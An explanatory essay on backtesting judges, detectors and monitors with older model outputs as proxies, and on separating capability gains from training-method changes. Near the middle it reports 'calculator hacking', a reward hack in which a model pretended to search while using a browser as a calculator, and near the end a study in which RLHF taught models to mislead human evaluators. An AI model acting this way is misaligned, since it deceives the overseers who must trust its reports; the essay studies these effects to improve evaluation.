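# Separating capability growth from training-method changes when older model outputs are backtested as proxies

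## Why older model outputs are used to stand in for future ones

AI systems increasingly read text that other AI systems wrote. A judge model grades another model's answers, a detector decides whether a person or a machine wrote an essay, and a monitor reviews a coding agent's actions. Developers test these systems on text from people and current language models. But the systems may stay in use after developers replace the models whose text they read. Evaluators can't collect samples from models that don't exist yet, so they let existing outputs stand in for future ones. One way to check a stand-in is to run a backtest, in which evaluators draw a conclusion from an older model's outputs and see whether it holds for a later model's. The later model is usually both more capable and trained differently, so if the conclusion doesn't hold, either difference could be the reason.

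The wider problem is distribution shift. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify a claim that an advanced system is safe, defines it as a systematic difference between the evaluation and deployment environments. One of its examples is a system whose behaviour changes once human evaluations become unreliable. AI systems also alter the environment they later encounter, which *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, calls auto-induced distribution shift.

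Text from more capable models may be hard to judge. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect evaluation to get harder as models produce more complex outputs, such as long documents or code with potential vulnerabilities. They also distinguish two ways a system can fail on unfamiliar inputs: it can become incompetent, or it can competently pursue something its designers did not intend. A judge could lose the ability to find the error in a proof, for example, or it could keep skilfully rewarding a confident tone that no longer goes along with correct answers.

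Predicting how a system will generalize does not yet work well enough to replace testing with stand-ins. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed models towards one trait at a time, from a list of 24, and measured what happened to the others. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning. Its best forecasts correlated with the measured effects at only about 0.35. Researchers therefore still need to test for these effects, which requires inputs.

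Evaluators can get stand-in inputs without waiting for a new model. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes a test of whether models that learned to tell low-quality responses from even worse ones can also pick the better of two good ones. The hope is that this resembles a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) moving from answers people can evaluate to answers they struggle to tell apart. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody can yet check it against superhuman answers. Older model outputs have a practical advantage because later models already exist, so an evaluator can make a prediction without using the later model and then check it against that model's outputs.

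### One judge, two dates

Take a judge that reads a mathematics question and two answers to it, one right and one wrong, both from the same language model, and picks the better one. An evaluator builds it in 2024 by collecting answers from a model of that year, labelling them with the known solutions, and fine-tuning the judge on the result. On fresh 2024 answers the judge picks correctly 80 per cent of the time. In 2026 the evaluator puts the same questions to a newer model and runs the unchanged judge on its answers. Now it picks correctly 70 per cent of the time. (The percentages are invented.)

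The 2024 answers are the *proxy*, existing outputs that stand in for those of a model not yet available. The 2026 answers are the *target*, the later outputs that the proxy had to represent. The judge is the *reading system*, the model, judge or detector whose performance the evaluator measures on both sets. In a *backtest*, the evaluator treats an earlier date as the present, makes a prediction from the proxy available then, and checks it against the target. The prediction here was 80 per cent, which was off by ten points.

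The evaluator wants to know how well a judge built on 2026 answers will perform on answers from 2028. The closest available test is to build a judge on 2024 answers and run it on answers from 2026.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran experiments of very nearly this form, and their judges lost accuracy on answers from newer, stronger models. Their way of setting up the problem is useful independently of the results. They treat a judge's input as a draw from two distributions, one of questions ($\mathcal{Q}$) and one of responses ($\mathcal{R}$), so that a question with a pair of answers comes from

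$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}.$$

Either part can shift over time. If the evaluator keeps the questions fixed, as in the running example, the ten points must come from the responses or from a fault in the test. The response distribution is an *output distribution*, the probabilities with which a model produces each possible output for a given set of inputs. Singh and colleagues say it can be characterized by style, content that depends on the model's capability, and quirks of the model family. A stronger model can differ from a weaker one in all three at once, though only the second depends on capability.

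The system that reads the old outputs can be the new model itself rather than a judge. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an already released model, cut them off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate in the new model's deployment, and compared the forecast with the real rate after release. They also ran the procedure retrospectively on earlier releases. The unreleased model reads its predecessor's turns in place of its own, so the old turns are a proxy in the sense above. The forecasts were informative across several versions of GPT-5, but Williams and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", the sudden changes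 in what a model can do in its environment that concern people worried about far more capable systems.

### How a language model is made

Knowing the stages of building a model makes it easier to see what can differ between the 2024 model and the 2026 model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and publish the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage, so Olmo 3 can serve as an example.

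During **pretraining**, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The *data mixture* is the share of that text that comes from each source, such as web pages, academic papers and code. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The resulting model continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

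In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses, which teaches the model to follow instructions and format its answers well (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million examples at this stage. Many of the responses came from other developers' models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out mentions of other developers, but one model's writing habits can plausibly pass to another through such responses.

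Preference training is a stage that uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. Olmo 3 uses DPO. For the version meant for ordinary chat, Ettinger and colleagues also adjusted the lengths of answers in the pairs to encourage concise replies.

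**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests. Ettinger and colleagues used roughly 100,000 prompts, including some general chat prompts for which no such rule exists, so a language model supplies the score. Their reasoning models write a long passage of working, called a *thinking trace*, before the final answer.

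A model **trained to use tools** learns to write calls to outside functions, such as a search engine, and to continue from the results. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's chat version includes examples made for this purpose. A tool-using model's output can be quite different from a chat answer. Williams and colleagues say a typical run by a software agent includes up to hundreds of tool calls.

### Several stages change at once

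Failed backtests are harder to interpret because developers rarely change only one training stage per release. Olmo 3 has the same tokenizer as its predecessor, Olmo 2, and the largest model in both generations has 32 billion parameters. But Ettinger and colleagues assembled new data for every stage, doubled the pretraining context length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, and restricted attention in three out of four layers to a sliding window. They added thinking traces to the data used before fine-tuning. For the reasoning models, they made preference pairs by pairing a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, whereas the Olmo 2 pipeline used a judge's ratings of answers from many models. They also extended reinforcement learning to code and general chat.

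The scores also changed considerably. The table compares Olmo 2's 32-billion-parameter chat model with Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning model of the same size produced by a longer run of reinforcement learning.

| Test | Olmo 2 Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 49.2 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.9 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 |
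| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.2 | 30.9 |

Suppose a judge built on the first model's answers does badly on the second's. The newer model's wrong answers may contain subtler mistakes, or they may just look different, with new phrasing or pages of working that the judge never saw in training. This is *confounding*: two possible causes, capability and training method, change together, so the result doesn't show the effect of each. Even with full documentation, the evaluator knows what changed but not which change caused the drop in performance. The two causes also overlap. The parameter count stayed the same, which means much of the gain in mathematics must have come from the training.

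For most commercial models, the evaluator doesn't have the list of changes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, against 58 a year earlier, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the 2025 index used revised questions and a different set of companies. A middle group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

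Training method looks like a plausible alternative to capability as an explanation for differences between older and newer model outputs. Hunter and colleagues increased the same traits by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, then compared the side effects on all the other traits. The side effects of fine-tuning one model correlated at 0.71 with those of fine-tuning other models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning aimed at the same trait. Knowing the method therefore told them more about the side effects than knowing the model. This evidence is limited because two of their three models are versions of the same 9-billion-parameter system, each combination ran only once, and traits like sycophancy and power-seeking have no direct bearing on whether a judge can follow a proof.

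### What the evaluator would do differently

The judge may have lost ten points because the 2026 model is more capable and makes mistakes that a judge of this strength cannot detect. If so, the gap should widen with each stronger model, and will probably exceed ten points by 2028. Retraining the judge on 2026 answers would recover only some of the loss at best, because unfamiliarity with those answers would not be the main cause. The evaluator would need a stronger judge, or a way of checking answers that doesn't depend on the judge finding the mistake unaided.

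Now suppose that the developer had introduced a new kind of reinforcement learning, and that the judge had trouble with thinking traces. The gap may then appear all at once in the first release trained this way and stay the same size while later releases get better at mathematics. A batch of fresh answers might close it. In that case, it makes sense to collect new data whenever the method changes, and there is no trend to extrapolate.

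Over four model generations, we would expect gaps of roughly 3, 6, 10 and 15 points if capability growth explains them, and roughly 0, 10, 10 and 9 points if training-method changes do. A single backtest that finds a 10-point gap is consistent with both explanations.

Some behaviours do appear suddenly. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1, in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They class it as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training assigns reward. This suggests that the behaviour came from training, though they did not isolate the cause.

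A longer series of backtests would help, but its shape can still mislead. Developers change something in the training method at nearly every release, and the small effects of these changes can add up to what looks like a steady capability trend. Capability can also jump, which can look like a change in method. Retraining on fresh data may help somewhat whether capability or method caused the decline, so a partial recovery does not by itself show which one did.

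The two possible mistakes differ in severity. An evaluator who mistakes a method effect for a capability effect may discard a judge that a week of data collection would have repaired. If the evaluator instead mistakes a capability effect for a method effect, they will retrain the judge, recover some of its accuracy, and use it on the next model's answers, where it will fail again by a larger margin.

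## What it means to separate capability from training method

An evaluator who says that a judge failed because the newer model is more capable is claiming that the judge would not have failed on a less capable model trained the same way. That model may not exist, so to check the claim, the evaluator needs some account of what it would be like. But developers can't change capability alone. They can train a model differently, give it more compute or prompt it better, and each of these can also change its text in other ways.

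### How method and scale affect the text

Write $S$ for scale, the compute and parameters that go into a model, and $M$ for *training method*, which covers everything else about how the developer made it. Write $C$ for *capability*, what the model can do when asked and trying, measured by success on a stated set of tasks. If $O$ is the output distribution, then

$$C = f(S, M), \qquad O = g(C, M).$$

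Scale and training method both affect a model's capability, which affects the text it produces. Training method also affects the text directly, by changing its style, its format and the model's default behavior.

Suppose a developer adds reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model solves more of them, and the mistakes it still makes may be subtler. That effect runs through $C$. The same training may also make answers longer or change how the model lays out its working, even on problems it could already solve. (The equations leave out any effect of scale on style that doesn't run through capability. They also hold prompting and the compute spent on each answer fixed.)

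Scale and method also influence each other. Some methods only help in large training runs, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have come up with such methods because they were scaling up compute anyway. If so, growth in scale can cause a change of method.

### GPT-5 was probably not a bigger training run

A newer model isn't always larger, though for a long time that was fair to assume of OpenAI's models. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5.

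It offered post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, as the explanation. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning techniques that made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimated that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

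Suppose an evaluator backtests a judge with GPT-4.5's answers as the proxy and GPT-5's as the target, and the judge does worse on GPT-5's. If the estimate is right, the evaluator can't attribute either the judge's failure or GPT-5's gains to a larger training run. Capability could still explain the failure, because GPT-5 was better at many tasks, including coding and search. The new method produced much of that improvement, so it could have caused the failure by raising $C$.

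Even the claim about scale has complications. The estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thought that total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher for GPT-5. A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

A model of GPT-4.5's size with GPT-5's post-training would help most here. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI, under competitive pressure, had too little time and experimental compute to build one. Evaluators will often lack the comparison they need for similar reasons.

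### A two-by-two example

The table uses invented numbers to show what an evaluator could measure if they had every model they wanted. For each of four models, it gives a judge's error rate, which is the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the wrong answer.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | 5% | 25% |
| **More capable** | 9% | 41% |

The proxy comes from the less capable model, trained with the old method, and the target comes from the more capable model, trained with the new one. The evaluator learns from a backtest only that the error rate rose by 36 percentage points, from 5% to 41%.

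How many of those 36 points are attributed to capability depends on which change is made first. If capability changes first, errors rise from 5 to 9, so capability accounts for 4 points and the change of method adds the other 32. If the method changes first, errors rise from 5 to 25, so method accounts for 20 points and capability adds the other 16, four times as many as in the first case.

The discrepancy comes from an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one cause depends on the level of the other. Its size here is

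$$41 - 9 - 25 + 5 = 12.$$

Changing capability alone adds 4 points and changing method alone adds 20, which leaves 12 points that appear only when both change. This could easily happen with a real judge, because a subtle mistake that is easy to see in a short answer might be hard to find among pages of correct algebra in a long thinking trace.

One way to get a single split is to average the two orders, which attributes $(4 + 16)/2 = 10$ points to capability and $(20 + 32)/2 = 26$ to method. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Its parts always add up to the total, but it achieves this by giving each cause half of the interaction. That equal division is a convention that nothing about the judge or the models justifies, and no two models in the table differ by 10 points or by 26. Reporting 4, 20 and 12 separately takes one more number but shows the size of the interaction.

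The size of the interaction also depends on the units. Greater capability multiplies errors by 1.8 under the old method and by 1.64 under the new one. If the separate effects simply multiplied, the last cell would be 45 per cent, slightly more than the actual 41. An interaction of plus 12 points therefore becomes a small shortfall from the expected value when effects are measured as ratios. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (Zoh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that there is no single way to quantify a causal effect, especially when researchers can rescale the outcome.

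Method and scale interact in real systems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which underlies current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Most of the other innovations they tested, such as newer ways of normalizing a network's internal values, gave small gains that stayed roughly constant as scale increased. The experiments measured only text prediction, in models with under 30 million parameters, so they show that such interactions exist but not how large one would be for a judge.

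### The argument that the question is ill-posed

One reaction to the table is that the evaluator asked a bad question. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974), made this argument about attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin argued that when causes interact, it is impossible in principle to say how much of the result each one produced.

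He also warned against using a share as a guide to action. Even if genes account for all of the variation in a trait in one population, a simple change of environment may still alter the trait completely. Likewise, a method share of 26 points would not mean that retraining the judge on new-method answers would recover 26 points.

In a separate argument from epidemiology, Hernán and Taubman held that "the effect of body mass index on mortality" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the index changed. Pearl (2018) quotes and disputes them in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives exercise and liposuction as examples of ways to change the index. Both can bring a person to the same index, but they may affect lifespan differently.

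The same reasoning applies to capability almost unchanged. A developer might raise a model's score on a mathematics test from 50 to 80 per cent by pretraining a larger network, adding reinforcement learning, or putting worked examples in the prompt. The three resulting systems could write different answers. "The effect of raising capability to 80 per cent" would then refer to three different effects on the judge.

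Pearl replies that a state can have effects even when nobody can alter it directly. The pressure of a gas changes only when its volume, temperature or amount changes, and changing any of them has side effects. But we can still sensibly ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. He therefore distinguishes the effect of obesity from the effect of a diet that reduces obesity, and thinks scientists need both. His critics' rule would also mean that high blood pressure could no longer count as a cause of anything.

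The reply works less well for capability than for pressure. The tyre responds to the pressure inside it, however that pressure came about. A capability score is an average over tasks, so two models that both score 80 per cent may fail on different questions and in different ways. The judge reads those mistakes without seeing the score. Pearl himself accepts that body mass index is a coarse stand-in for obesity, which he would describe by a set of factors. Capability also needs to be described by a set of factors, and an evaluator can measure only some of them.

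These arguments refute the idea of one true percentage for capability, but they don't show that the four error rates are meaningless or that an evaluator can learn nothing by comparing them.

### Naming the intervention

The question becomes answerable when the evaluator specifies which two models to compare. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argues for defining the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause present minus its level under a stated alternative, with background conditions held appropriately constant. For example, a kick has one effect on a ball compared with leaving it alone and another compared with throwing it, and neither is the single correct measure of the kick's effect.

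For the judge, two comparisons are especially useful:

- **More scale under a fixed method.** The developer keeps the old recipe and trains a larger model. If that produces the more capable old-method model in the table, errors rise by 4 points.
- **A new method at matched task success.** The developer changes the recipe, and the evaluator picks a model that solves the same share of problems as the old one. Errors rise by 20 points, all through the direct path from method to text.

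The right comparison depends on the decision. If the evaluator expects the developer to keep the new method and make the next model more capable, the step from 25 to 41 matters most, because it shows the effect of greater capability under the method the next model will use. The evaluator should therefore start from 16 points, not from 4 or the averaged 10. Unless something in the answers actively misled the judge, the next step would probably be smaller, because another 16 points would take errors to 57 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss.

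The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gains for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. The gains grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but don't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Both comparisons need more detail. To scale up under a fixed method, a developer needs a rule for dividing extra compute between more parameters and more data, and that rule is part of the method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing an influential 2020 rule with a better one from 2022 had the same effect as using about 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of 2023 models, with a smaller gain at smaller scales. Whether two models match in task success depends on the tasks used. Olmo 3.1 Think scored far above Olmo 2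 in mathematics but below it in factual recall, so models matched on one could differ widely on the other.

An evaluator may want to attribute a result to capability in general, however it was produced. Zoh and colleagues quote a test that Yanovski and others proposed for weight loss. Researchers can't assign people to lose weight, but they can assign them to several treatments that cause weight loss through different mechanisms. If health improves by a similar amount in each group, it may be reasonable to credit the weight loss itself.

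An evaluator could test a judge the same way, raising task success separately with a larger model, with more reinforcement learning, and by keeping the best of several attempts from one model. If the judge's errors rise by about the same amount at the same level of success, capability is a good explanation. If the increases differ a lot between methods, the evaluator should name the method. Open models make some of these comparisons possible.

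### Using a capability score alone

An evaluator could forecast the judge's error rate on the next model by plotting past error rates against a general capability score alone if the judge had equal error rates on models with equal scores. In the equations, $M$ would then affect $O$ only through $C$. This condition fails badly in the invented table, where the two less capable models have the same task success but the judge's error rates on them are 5 and 25 per cent.

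Capability scores are still useful for ranking and matching models. But a score measures how well a model performs, and separating the sources of that performance takes further assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which relates models' capability scores to their training compute, assumes in its main estimate that better methods raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. It also considers an interaction between the two, in which the gain from a better method grows with compute, but leaves measuring this to future work.

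Averages can also hide large changes in behaviour. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had language models hold emotional-support conversations and used other models to rate them from 1 to 10 on nine qualities. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the average score fell by 0.32, but the score for holding back from advice when a person wants to be heard fell by 2.44.

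The researchers then told GPT-5 to listen and reflect rather than advise, and its score on that quality rose by 3.46. Two judges from other developers gave gains less than half as large, though still clearly above zero. GPT-5 had evidently kept the ability but stopped using it by default. A reading system given only default replies would therefore receive text that had changed a good deal, even though the average score had barely moved. That average measures conversational quality rather than success on tasks with known answers, and the ratings agreed only moderately with people's own, so this example illustrates the danger but doesn't directly test capability scores.

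Huang and colleagues also ran into confounding. Three reasoning models had scored roughly two points or more below comparable chat models on restraint, which suggested that reasoning training harmed restraint. But when they switched reasoning on and off in each of 11 models, the pooled restraint score was 0.17 points higher with reasoning on, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they withdrew the claim.

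They also found that a model's generation predicted the quality of its support better than its parameter count did, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.57 across 15 Qwen models. They attribute this to the post-training recipe. They may be right, but a new generation usually also brings new data and greater capability, so the correlation can't show that the recipe is responsible.

A score is probably good enough within a series of models that one developer trained in nearly the same way. When the training method changes, the evaluator should first check that the judge makes about as many errors on old-method models as on new-method models with the same score.

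### What to do with each verdict

The 5 and 41 per cent results fit other tables as well as they fit the one above. If the more capable old-method model also gave 41 per cent and the less capable new-method model gave 5 per cent, capability would explain the whole difference. If those two results were swapped, the training method would explain it. The evaluator should therefore treat the cause as undetermined by default, and change that verdict only with evidence about the missing cells.

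| Verdict | Evidence that would support it | What to predict | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Errors rise with task success by a similar amount, whichever method produced the gain | More errors with each more capable release, even if the method stays the same | Find a stronger judge or a way to check answers without one |
| **Method** | Errors differ between methods at equal task success, and change little with scale under a fixed method | A jump when the method changes, and little movement between changes | Label fresh answers after each change of method and test whether retraining helps |
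| **Interaction** | Greater capability adds more errors, or fewer, under the new method than under the old | The next capability gain will have an effect close to the one measured under the current method | Forecast only from models made with the current method, and measure again when it changes |
| **Undetermined** | Only the proxy and target results, or comparisons that conflict | Either a one-off jump or a growing gap | Look for models that fill the missing cells, and don't rely on the judge alone for newer answers |

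## Listing what changed: preference training and data mixtures

To fill the missing cells, an evaluator first needs a list of what changed between the proxy's model and the target's, and some idea of how each change affects the text. Preference training is a good place to start because its result has an exact formula in the idealized case.

### How rewards reweight a model's answers

In RLHF, developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. That earlier model is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

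$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It is zero when the two behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

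The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Fix one prompt, and add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

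$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

So $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the formula. The solution is unique. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. DPO targets the same solution.

Under the formula, preference training only changes the probabilities of answers the reference model could already give. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities.

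Suppose the reference model numbers the steps of its working in 10 per cent of its answers. Raters like this, so a numbered answer gets a reward 1 higher than an otherwise equal answer, and $\beta = 0.25$. Training multiplies the odds of a numbered answer by $e^{1/0.25} = e^4 \approx 54.6$, which raises them from 1 to 9 to about 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of answers. The model gains no new ability, because it could already have written every one of these answers. If numbering has no bearing on correctness, it solves as many problems as before.

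A judge's error rate could still change a lot. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer in 10 per cent of ordinary pairs and 30 per cent of pairs with numbered steps, where both answers in a pair share the same style. Its overall error rate is 12 per cent before training and 27 per cent after. The evaluator could have predicted this failure from the proxy alone by splitting the judge's errors by style, but only if the proxy contained enough answers in that style. With $\beta = 0.1$, a style that starts at one answer in 10,000 ends up in 69 per cent of answers, and a proxy of a thousand answers would probably contain none.

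The same arithmetic applies when training rewards correct answers. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time could rise to 86 per cent, which counts as a gain in capability. So reweighting is a pure method effect only if the reward doesn't track success on the tasks the evaluator uses to measure capability.

Real training also departs from the formula. Some developers drop the penalty, and then any distribution over the highest-scoring answers is optimal. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that even with a penalty, common settings, such as a small $\beta$, tend to make training target a concentrated set of outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may not be able to represent the ideal distribution. With a small $\beta$, training may then settle on a few valid answers and lose the variety the penalty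 was supposed to protect. This prediction is qualitative, so experiments have to measure the size of the effect.

### Less variety, and where it goes

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) reports an early controlled test. It compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that summarized Reddit posts, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF added afterward. Each version generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike in word sequences and meaning, though a third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but by less.

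When Kirk and colleagues raised $\beta$, the 16 summaries became even less diverse, although the change should have pulled the model back towards its more diverse starting point. The formula is a reasonable guide to which traits will become more common, but this result suggests it is unreliable for predicting diversity.

More recent work suggests that the data matter as much as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through every stage after pretraining. The reasoning and chat versions go through the same three stages with different data. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, excluding thinking traces. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

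| Stage | Reasoning version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

DPO removed 4 points of diversity from the reasoning version and 23 from the chat version, so an evaluator who knows only that a developer added DPO can't predict how much the answers narrowed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They say the reasoning version had learned from just two teacher models and had little diversity left to lose by the time it reached DPO. Six other models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93 per cent of their diversity on average. The comparison between the chat and reasoning versions is imperfect because the chat version's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned reasoning version. It also covers only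 one size of one model family.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, 83 per cent of the drop remained on a test of following formatting instructions, so the models had converged on fewer ways of doing that task. On a set of short programming problems, only 38 per cent remained, and the rest of the drop came from the models writing fewer faulty programs. A fall in diversity can therefore partly reflect greater capability, and an evaluator who wants to use it as evidence of a method change should measure it on correct answers.

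Wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. In the reasoning version's short stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A detector that relies on word statistics would therefore respond to a different change than a judge that reads for content.

Narrowing also affects how many answers the backtest should sample per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 16 answers from a finished model contained about as much variety as 1.3 completely different ones. Extra answers from such a model provide very little information, so it would be better to use the same effort to test more questions.

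### Vocabulary and length

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked at why language models overuse certain words. They cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue the first halves, one version from before preference training and one from after. The later version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the earlier one. "Nuanced" rose by over 8,300 per cent, but that figure is very unstable because the earlier version had used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. Of the 814 words that the later version used significantly more often than the earlier one, 813 were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

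The two versions also differ in instruction tuning, safety training and training for tool use. To test whether preferences could be responsible, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how many of these words they contained. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, people chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time, a small but statistically clear preference.

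Even a preference this slight, which no single rater would notice, could become obvious in the output. Reward models are usually built so that a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which for 52.4 per cent is about 0.096. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, this gap multiplies the odds of the preferred style by $e^{0.096/0.05} \approx 6.8$, so a style found in 10 per cent of answers would rise to 43 per cent. Llama's developers used DPO and the raters compared whole abstracts, so the calculation doesn't reproduce what happened to any particular word.

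Such changes can reverse. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that raters may treat "delve" differently from other overused words, and suggests that public awareness of this overuse could influence later rounds of RLHF. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a word that became more common between the last two releases will continue to do so.

The evidence on length is more limited. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, but the Olmo 3 developers adjusted their preference pairs to make chat answers shorter. Length depends on what the developer rewards, and it is easy to measure directly.

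Changes in wording seem to affect systems that read text. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) tested detectors trained on text from seven language models, with giveaways such as bullet points and stock openings removed. The detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training data and much worse when the prompt, model or subject changed. These changes in accuracy correlated with shifts in features such as verb tense and pronoun frequency, with some correlations above 0.7. No feature explained every case, and with 80 features tested, a few strong correlations could easily arise by chance. These features are worth measuring in a backtest, but they aren't enough to identify the cause of a failure.

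### When a method change looks like capability

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows experimentally that when a judge misses mistakes, their subtlety is an unreliable sign that capability, rather than training method, is responsible.

Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The rewards approximated human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of this task and the other on general human preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. New evaluators then had three minutes per question or ten minutes per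 program to decide whether the model was right.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

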